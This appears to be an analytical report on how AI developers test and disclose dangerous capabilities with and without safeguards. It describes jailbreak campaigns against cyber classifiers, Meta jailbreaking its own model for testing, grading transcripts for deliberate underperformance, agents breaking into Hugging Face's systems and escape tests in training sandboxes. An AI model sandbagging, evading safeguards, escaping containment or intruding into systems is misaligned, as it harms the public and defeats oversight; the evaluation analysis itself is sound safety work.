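The blogger thezvi also doubted the scores themselves. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he argued that o1 did so badly on many of the tests that he could not take them seriously as a measure of its abilities, and that OpenAI had largely not tested the version of o1 it released. OpenAI conceded part of this in the card, describing its results as a lower bound and warning that the production model's figures might differ. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had similar trouble with an earlier version of o1. Its first attempts at adapting the tools around the model raised performance significantly, and it estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools.

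### One capability test and two internal reports

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work, and kept High and Critical. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. The remaining tracked areas were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

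Capability tests under version 2 should approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the AI model. Testers use the model's most capable settings, the best available tools, and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on those tests. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

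The requirement about refusals improves on the o1 card's definition of a pre-mitigation model. The card defined it as a model that had not had certain training, whereas version 2's requirement depends on how the model behaves on the tests. A model that still refused one in five dangerous questions would not qualify, however OpenAI had trained it.

The results then go through several steps inside the company:

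1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how severe harm could come about, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains.
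5. The group recommends whether to deploy the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as the new name for the scorecard, but the report no longer has a post-mitigation column. In its list of changes, OpenAI called rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It now assesses each type of safeguard with suitable methods. For refusals, these include attacks by experts and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. For monitoring, OpenAI might measure how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices, or how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

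The public receives less information than the advisory group. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model. It promises safeguard information only for models beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise both the results and the safeguard information, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property.

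### What readers gained and lost

OpenAI's criticism of the old method is largely right. In the o1 results, most of the differences between versions were too small to interpret, and there was often no score where refusals mattered most. Rerunning a test is also a weak check on safeguards if the testers try each question only once, as the invented example of model A showed. But the 2023 framework called for worst-case testing of the safeguarded model too, so the method could have been more demanding than it was in practice.

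Version 2 comes close to Bowen and colleagues' own experiment, which measured capability with one set of questions and compliance with another. But Bowen and colleagues want safeguard results published even for models without dangerous capabilities, while version 2 allows OpenAI to release a model below High without publishing anything about its safeguards.

Version 2 also removed the fixed standard for release. The beta allowed release only if a model's post-mitigation rating was medium or lower, and outsiders could at least compare that rating with the published definition of medium. Under version 2, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the advisory group judges whether they do. OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, show that the change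 does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company.

Outside checks became weaker too. In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. Version 2 provides for outside capability tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". The beta's audits could have revealed, for example, that a test version still refused requests. Unless a system card states the refusal rate, readers have to trust OpenAI that it was negligible.

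OpenAI still ties security requirements to capability. A model that reaches High in any category needs stronger protection for its weights, regardless of its safeguards against misuse. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first system card under version 2. The advisory group placed both models below High in all three categories, so version 2 did not require OpenAI to describe their safeguards publicly. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might have reached Critical.

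OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute was among those that evaluated it, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

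By early September OpenAI's assessment was firm. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra came out, states that the model meets the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold concerns capability, so good refusals do not change the assessment. Under the beta, OpenAI would also have had to give Astra a post-mitigation rating of medium or below before releasing it. Version 2 has no such rating, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra would have met the old limit.

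The thresholds also changed. Under the 2023 beta, a Critical model had to be able either to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects" or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Version 2 kept the second condition but narrowed the first to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model could therefore reach Critical under version 2 but not under the beta, so the word does not mean quite the same thing in documents from the two periods.

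Version 2 sets no standard for safeguards at this level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified one. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the protections OpenAI introduced, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. These are sensible measures against theft, but readers can't tell from a list how strong the protections had to be, and version 2 has no standard to compare them with.

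Astra's safeguards differ by customer. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access scheme. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the ordinary version at launch handled only defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and blocked requests to create exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

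A single post-mitigation score would describe either the public version of Astra or the approved users' version, which has lighter safeguards, but not both. OpenAI can justify the lighter safeguards with its trust-based access argument. The only check that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists for that argument is to widen access gradually while watching for abuse, so most of the evidence would come from people who already have access to the dangerous capability. A report on Astra would ideally cover the two versions separately and say how OpenAI chooses the approved users.

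Understanding the scores reported at launch still depends on knowing which version was tested. Android Central reported scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A perfect score leaves no room for refusals, so if ExploitBench asks for working exploits, as its name suggests, the score can hardly have come from a version that blocks them. The 42.4% is harder to interpret. If the version tested hardly ever refused, as the framework requires, the model couldn't complete more than half of the tasks. Otherwise, some of the failures could be refusals, and the score would understate what a thief could do with Astra.

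OpenAI (2026) has also updated the system card since the launch. In September 2026, it added results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Version 2 requires a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Running Astra as an always-on agent might be such a change, since it gives the model more time and more chances to act.

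### The Frontier Governance Framework and the promised rewrite

OpenAI now has a second policy document on these risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond the law.

The governance framework and version 2 overlap considerably. The highest of the governance framework's three cyber tiers has almost the same wording as version 2's Critical threshold. But the governance framework covers smaller disasters, with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while version 2 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework also adds a "harmful manipulation" category, similar to the old persuasion category, although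 OpenAI thinks monitoring after release addresses much of that risk better than testing beforehand.

The governance framework does not require OpenAI to test a version of the model that does not refuse, or to report results with and without safeguards. In the framework, OpenAI commits to "state-of-the-art" evaluations of capabilities and safeguards, and treats any capability result as a lower bound. It bases deployment decisions on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI records its assessment in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. A developer could satisfy this text with a capability score from a model that often refuses, as long as it could defend the evaluation as state of the art.

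The commitment to refusal-free testing therefore rests on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is revising. The Free Press Journal reported the announcement in August 2026 (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the document dated back to 2023. It does not appear to have published a third version by mid-November.

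OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) suggests where the company's approach is heading. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. At each stage it evaluates both the model and its safeguards. It also runs a safeguard robustness test in which teams of its strongest models try to escape from the closed systems where it trains new ones. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

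A safety case could combine the capability result and the evidence on safeguards, which OpenAI has reported separately since 2025. Its value to outsiders will depend largely on whether OpenAI publishes the safety case and whether the new framework keeps the rule about refusals. If the new framework drops that rule, the Frontier Governance Framework will not replace it.

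## Anthropic: helpful-only testing, and one model released under two levels of safeguards

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities on versions of its models that rarely refuse. It now calls these versions "helpful-only", which is clearer than "low-refusal", the term Bowen and colleagues criticised in early 2025. In June 2026 it also released what it describes as the same underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Anthropic published few comparisons of dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards, although having both forms should make such comparisons easy.

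### Many snapshots, few published scores

A snapshot is a copy of a model saved during training. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, several that had gone through broad safety training, and the final release candidate. A developer that tests during training can detect a dangerous capability as it emerges, and can compare snapshots to see how much safety training lowers a score.

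How much of this readers can work out depends on what the developer publishes. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60, and its helpful-only snapshot scores 70, its safety-trained snapshot 40 and its release candidate 45. If the developer publishes all three scores, readers can see the effect of safety training. If it publishes only the highest, readers get an estimate of the worst case but can't tell how the released model performs. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be a little too high. If three equally capable snapshots each have a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points above their true score on average. If the developer reports only that the model crossed the threshold, readers can't tell whether it scored 61 or 95.

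Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports one score from one version of the model for most tests, then gives a verdict on each threshold. Anthropic bases those verdicts on the release candidates and on trends during training, but the biology results include no scores from successive snapshots, so readers can't check the trends. For an index of general capability, Anthropic uses the best score across snapshots. It compares Mythos 5's 161.3 with 158.9, the highest score for any snapshot of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

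One of the virology tests shows that a threshold alone can mislead. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and the newer Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic doesn't think the newer model is less capable, and attributes the drop to shorter answers that skip small steps the marking scheme rewards. In a pass-or-fail report, the drop would look like a loss of dangerous capability.

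In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic could therefore base its verdict on automated AI research on what it had already established about that older, stronger model. Readers learn that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than the older model, but not how much less capable it is.

Anthropic checks its test transcripts for refusals too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, on a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one. To interpret the helpful-only model's scores, readers need that model's own refusal rate, which a count for the whole sample would not give.

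### Which version of the model produced which result

The June results come from three versions of the model.

| Version | Refusal training | Added classifiers | Main dangerous capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, from an earlier snapshot | Trained away | Off | Known biological weapons, expert red teaming, trials with people, influence campaigns |
| Mythos 5, final | Active | Off | Design of new biological sequences, a biology exercise with a harmless goal, cyber attacks |
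| Fable 5 | Active | On | Attempts to get round the cyber safeguards |

Fable 5's added classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The safeguard against frontier AI development originally modified the model's capabilities while it ran. Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic revised it to describe the same fallback to Opus 4.8 instead. A safeguard like the original could have lowered a test score without causing any refusals.

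When Anthropic says Mythos 5 has no safeguards, it means no safeguards outside the model's weights. The model still has its refusal training, and it refused about 90% of malicious requests to a coding agent and 86% of harmful computer tasks. Its scores therefore count as pre-mitigation results only on tests where it didn't refuse.

There is some evidence that it didn't in the cyber tests. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, including 500 transcripts of Mythos 5 working on cyber-related tasks. Researchers then read the nine transcripts with the most worrying grades, and none was a cyber refusal. If the 500 are a representative sample and the grader missed nothing obvious, the true refusal rate is probably below about 0.6%, which would be negligible by OpenAI's standard as well.

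The helpful-only version considered refusing or decided not to try very hard in eight of the 1,700 transcripts from tests on known biological weapons. Two of the eight came from a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past synthesis companies' screening. In both, the model stated that it did not want to optimise too hard for evasion. It produced viable designs for only two of ten pathogens on this test, while Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten. Hesitation could have lowered this score. Anthropic doubts that the hesitation mattered much, because the model still did the tasks and openly listed the weaknesses of its answers. The small number of cases supports that view, but the screening score deserves less trust than the others.

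Anthropic also did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Bowen and colleagues ask for more evidence than an expectation, and Anthropic could easily have provided some by running both versions on a few harmless science tests.

### Significant uplift below the threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic writes that, without safeguards, the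 model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two statements are compatible, because CB-2 requires a model to replace an expert, and a model can help a well-funded team a great deal without doing that. Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three plant specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

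Six teams provide only weak evidence. If the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result suggests that the specialists had no large advantage, but it doesn't show that generalists do better with the model. The teams used the final Mythos 5, but its refusal training hardly matters here because protecting rice is not the kind of task such training targets.

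The opposing evidence came mostly from helpful-only testing. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, tended to propose over-complicated designs, and carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. In a trial where five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, non-experts reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work.

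The definition of the threshold matters as much as this evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for catastrophic risks, made CB-2 harder to reach. He says the threshold used to cover models that significantly help threat actors, and now covers only those that replace world-leading specialists. He objects that Anthropic called this a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card, although the policy describes it as a revision. If he is right about the older wording, Anthropic comes close to saying, in its sentence about significant uplift, that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Someone who saw only "CB-2 not crossed" for two successive models couldn't tell whether the newer model was safe or Anthropic had raised the threshold.

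The capability result also matters for theft, which Fable 5's classifiers do not prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It kept its existing AI Safety Level 3 security. It does not think such states currently prioritize this, or that the risk of access is higher than for other models on the market. It rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models. This disclosure is more useful than the CB-2 verdict because readers can learn from it that the weights would be valuable to a thief even though the model is officially below the threshold.

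### Measured and implied comparisons

Anthropic reports scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on a few general tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. These tests measure how much performance ordinary users lose because of the safeguards, not how much the safeguards reduce a dangerous capability.

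The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line coding tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because the classifiers sent 20.9% of Fable 5's trials to Opus 4.8 partway through. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If the flagged trials were typical, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%. It may have scored lower because the flagged tasks were harder or because switching models mid-task hurts performance. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 89 tasks.

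The two configurations performed almost identically on a broad set of harmful requests. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.1% of the time and Fable 5 96.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers target a few high-risk fields, while this test covers 16 policy areas, so the similar scores don't mean the classifiers are ineffective.

Anthropic comes closest to a paired dangerous capability result in its tests of influence campaigns on simulated social media. It reports that helpful-only Mythos 5 completed 67.1% of the success criteria for a voter suppression campaign and 46.8% for a campaign to inflame social divisions. The fully trained model refused both essentially from the first turn, so its score must be close to zero, although Anthropic gives no figure. This is a clear effect of refusal training, but only on people who ask openly and accept the first refusal.

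Anthropic published scores on cyber attack tests only for Mythos 5. It reasoned that Fable 5's classifiers fire so consistently on these tests that its performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Readers can therefore compare Mythos 5 and Fable 5 indirectly, using Opus 4.8's scores in place of Fable 5's.

| Cyber test | Mythos 5, classifiers off | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
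| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a working attack on a browser engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: serious flaw found and partly exploited | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaw reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147: full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The implied effect of the safeguards varies greatly between tests. They remove most of the model's ability to exploit Firefox but lower its CyberGym score by only about six points. The CyberGym drop is small because an older model answers requests that trigger the classifiers, and it is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws.

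Opus 4.8 is an imperfect stand-in, and the real figure could be lower or higher than 40%. Its ExploitBench score comes from a run with all safeguards off, whereas Fable 5 users who reach Opus 4.8 also face that model's own cyber safeguards, which could lower the score. But the classifiers, which flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300 to do so. The stronger model handled the attempt until then, and Opus 4.8 might benefit from its progress. Anthropic's programming interface blocks a flagged request unless the customer has set up a fallback, so the same attack could produce a different score there.

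Anthropic could have settled these questions by publishing Fable 5's scores on the same four tests. It had evidently already run the classifiers on those tests.

### Attacks on the cyber classifiers

Anthropic's evidence on safeguards consists mainly of attempts to break them. The cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Whether the exchange is blocked depends on both results.

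For most of these attacks, Anthropic used tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would indicate a block rather than a lack of skill. It then built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could split a task into smaller pieces and rewind the conversation after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards.

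This is strong evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are better than its predecessors', at least against this attacker. Mythos 5's score on the same tasks with the classifiers off is missing. It would probably be high, since the much weaker Opus 4.6, which has no blocking cyber safeguards, completed most of the tasks.

Multiplying Mythos 5's success rate by the attacker's does not give a reliable score for Fable 5. Mythos 5 writes a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials and the attacker succeeds 5% of the time, so the product is about 4.4%. But the 5% comes from short tasks, some of them simple, and the rate might be much lower for a full exploit. An attacker who gets through once could also reuse the method, so the successes would not be spread evenly. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, succeeds in 8.8% of Firefox trials when its safeguards are off, so a score below that would depend on its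 safeguards as well as Fable 5's. A valid comparison would need the same attacker to try the same tasks on both configurations.

Anthropic also ran a public bug bounty with the testing company Gray Swan, inviting people to attack Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The bounty received about 100,000 attempts, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Two people or teams each got a single task past the safeguards, both among the simpler ones. A private competition on Fable 5 had 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

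The 100,000 attempts were a limited test. Anthropic estimates that they represent roughly 1,000 hours of effort, or about 36 seconds each. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind after a block. Longer efforts got further. After spending five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch version, the outside tester Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. The UK's AI Security Institute had partial jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards within days.

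Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim that they are unbreakable. It promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. The protection can therefore change from week to week while the weights stay the same, so reports of a post-mitigation score should give the date as well as the configuration.

Readers got much less evidence about the biological safeguards. Anthropic judged that the new classifiers significantly reduce the risk from novel weapons, but left a comprehensive review of the classifiers to a forthcoming Risk Report. At launch, outsiders had detailed findings on what the model could do without safeguards and a conclusion that the remaining risk was low, but not the measurements connecting the two.

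### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released a successor in September 2026, again in two forms with the same weights. It again judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The labels became harder to follow in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but a later passage describes it as having none. The card also defines the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, so readers could easily confuse the two, although only Mythos 5.1 has refusal training. Approved customers may get a third arrangement, because Anthropic relaxes biological and cyber safeguards through separate verification programmes.

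People without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can also use some of its abilities through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic offers the product to all its enterprise customers. Neither the general Fable 5.1 result nor the Mythos 5.1 result describes what someone could do through Claude Security.

Fable 5.1's safeguards also allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Opus scores can no longer stand in for Fable scores on this work, because Fable 5.1 does it itself. If a future report showed Fable 5.1 finding more vulnerabilities than Fable 5, part of the increase would come from the policy change rather than greater capability.

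The new influence campaign result shows another limit of threshold reporting. Anthropic's upper threshold, Tier 2, covers a model that can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below this level. It also reported that helpful-only Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed for an autonomous campaign. But helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the Tier 2 range. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets are simulated, not human.

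There is a reasonable case for this verdict. A model that fails in a simulation would probably fail in reality too, while one that succeeds might still struggle with real people. But then even the highest score can't show that a model has crossed the threshold, so the test can only clear models. Anthropic needs a harder test before its next verdict can be very informative.

### Risk Reports and what stays unpublished

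Version 3 of the RSP, which took effect in February 2026, makes Risk Reports a central part of Anthropic's disclosure. Each report considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together for all of the company's models at the time. Anthropic says the policy does not require a new report with every model. But if a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks the company has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of how the new model changes its earlier conclusions. It did this for Mythos 5 in the system card.

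In that explanation, Anthropic says what it must analyse but sets no limit on how often a test version may refuse. The release candidates it judges have refusal training, so a company that followed the explanation literally could clear a model because it refused the test tasks. Anthropic avoids this in practice by using helpful-only versions where refusals would distort the result, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a written rule to the same effect.

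The process also lets Anthropic write less about whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge what would happen if those safeguards failed.

Risk Reports could fill the gap by presenting capability and safeguard results together, but their coverage varies. Anthropic's earlier risk report on Opus 4.6 covers sabotage by the model itself and excludes cases where people's intentional harmful actions are central, so readers can't use it to compare misuse with and without safeguards. The August 2026 Risk Report is public in redacted form.

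Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not dramatically speeding up AI research, partly based on internal measures that it does not publish. It says these measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, but it gives no figure showing how close the company is to such a doubling.

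## Google, Meta and xAI: what their reports say about the version tested

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they test for dangerous capabilities using versions of their models that rarely refuse. Google, Meta and xAI publish similar reports, but readers often have to work out what a score measures. Readers need to know which version the company tested, whether it counted refusals as failures, whether it also published results with safeguards, and whether it gave numbers or only a verdict. Of the three, Meta now answers these questions most fully. xAI publishes plenty of scores but explains little about how it got them, and Google leaves the most unanswered.

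### Google: an earlier version and a final one

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that condition. By this definition, a test for a critical level should measure the model without safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

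In its Gemini 3 Pro results, Google distinguishes model versions by date, not by safeguards. It ran its full set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" and then did limited extra testing on the final one. Outside testers also had an earlier version, while the main cyber results come from the final version. Google found no material change in capability between the earlier and final versions, but this doesn't show whether either version refused. In its main account of the CBRN and cyber tests, Google gives no refusal rate, mentions no helpful-only variant and doesn't explain how it scored refusals.

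The version tested matters most for the CBRN conclusion. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level, largely because its answers to open questions were accurate but lacked the detail that an attacker with low to medium resources would need. The model may not have known the details, or its safety training may have led it to leave them out. Anthropic acknowledged the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's outside testers also found too little detail, but if their version had the same safety training, their finding doesn't show which explanation is correct.

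Meta's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro give a rough idea of how much refusals could have affected Google's results for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 60% of requests on a test of dangerous biology topics. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting, it refused only 2.2% of the questions that specialists had marked for refusal. If Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly in Google's tests, refusals would hardly have affected its multiple-choice scores, but they could have weakened its answers in red-teaming, where experts tried to extract help for specific attack scenarios. Google DeepMind has previously let outside testers turn off safety filters, but doing so would not rule out weaker answers, because the model would keep its refusal training.

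The cyber results are easier to interpret because occasional refusals would make little difference to them. Google gave a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, and Google cited this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

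Repeated attempts don't help if a model always refuses the same challenge. Such refusals are more likely with a simulated attack than with a short puzzle, so a refusal rate would be most useful for the 13 challenges on which Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and would probably have noticed if the model had declined to take part, but readers have to rely on that review.

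Google changed its standard for CBRN between models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, though later analysis convinced the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did better than Deep Think on a set of practical biology tasks and about equally well on the VCT, but did not reach the alert threshold. Google had meanwhile revised its framework to focus on the extra harm it would expect in the real world, rather than mainly on capability. The new standard may be better, but the change makes the verdicts on the two models hard to compare.

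Google says it deploys safeguards against cyber misuse and believes they substantially reduce the risk, but it gives no figure to support that claim. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card reports results for content safety, which covers ordinary harmful content, as changes from Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can see whether the newer model improved, but they need the older model's results to know how often the newer one still fails.

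Google also doesn't produce a detailed report for every version. It promised one technical report per model family in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that this could leave specialised versions, such as those tuned for cybersecurity, without separate results, even though fine-tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's page of safety reports still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report. Readers can't infer from that report how Google tested Gemini 4 Argon, which the company announced in September.

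### Meta: a helpful-only model that still refused

Meta included a single sentence on uplift in its Llama 3.1 report, and has since published more than 150 pages on Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta says the new reports will explain how it tested its models, what it found and where its evaluations fell short.

The April report distinguishes three configurations. Muse Spark is the model with its safety training but without filters or the product's standing instructions. The helpful-only variant lacks that training. Meta AI is the complete product. For chemistry and biology, Meta tested the final Muse Spark where it could, and switched to the helpful-only variant where refusals were frequent enough to affect the results. Meta removed refusals before scoring.

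That choice can change a score considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Meta tested for comparison, refused 11.2% of the questions in WMDP-Chem, the chemistry test that Bowen and colleagues had used, and got 81.0% of the rest right. If Meta had counted the refusals as wrong answers, the score would have been about 72%, understating the model's knowledge of chemistry. But removing refusals makes the score too high if a model mostly refuses the hardest questions.

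Meta's most sensitive tests covered 44 tasks that might stop an attacker who lacked a model's help, from making a chemical agent to planning its use. Even the helpful-only variant refused a significant share of them, because it contained traces of safety data that Meta could not fully remove. Meta therefore jailbroke the variant with instructions that replaced its safety policy, and excluded the refusals that remained. The model then earned at least half of the available points, a level Meta calls "possibly enabling", on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. Without the jailbreak, refusals could have distorted these results.

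These results are still a lower bound, since the model had no tools or internet access. Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users could not get the weights. That assumption is reasonable for customers of a closed product, but the results don't show how much more someone who stole the weights could achieve by training the model on dangerous material.

The summary table of capability scores is misleading about the version tested. Meta attributes all the results in it to Muse Spark "as-is", but in later charts attributes some of the same scores, including those for WMDP-Chem, to the helpful-only variant. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, is no clearer. It uses "Muse Spark 1.1" to mean the helpful-only variant in the cyber capability tests and the model with refusal training in the later safety tests.

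For version 1.1, all of Meta's chemical, biological and cyber capability scores came from the helpful-only variant, while its refusal rates for chemistry and biology came from the complete system.

| Subject | Capability of the helpful-only variant | Refusals by the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.0% on the VCT | 97.7% of requests, or 96.8% with standard jailbreaks |
| Chemistry | 87.0% on WMDP-Chem | 99.8% of requests, or 99.4% with standard jailbreaks |

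This resembles the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, but the questions differ, so multiplying the two figures would not give a score for the safeguarded product. Meta also used fixed templates for the standard jailbreaks and applied them in the same way to every request, so the results don't show how well the system would resist someone who keeps adapting their approach.

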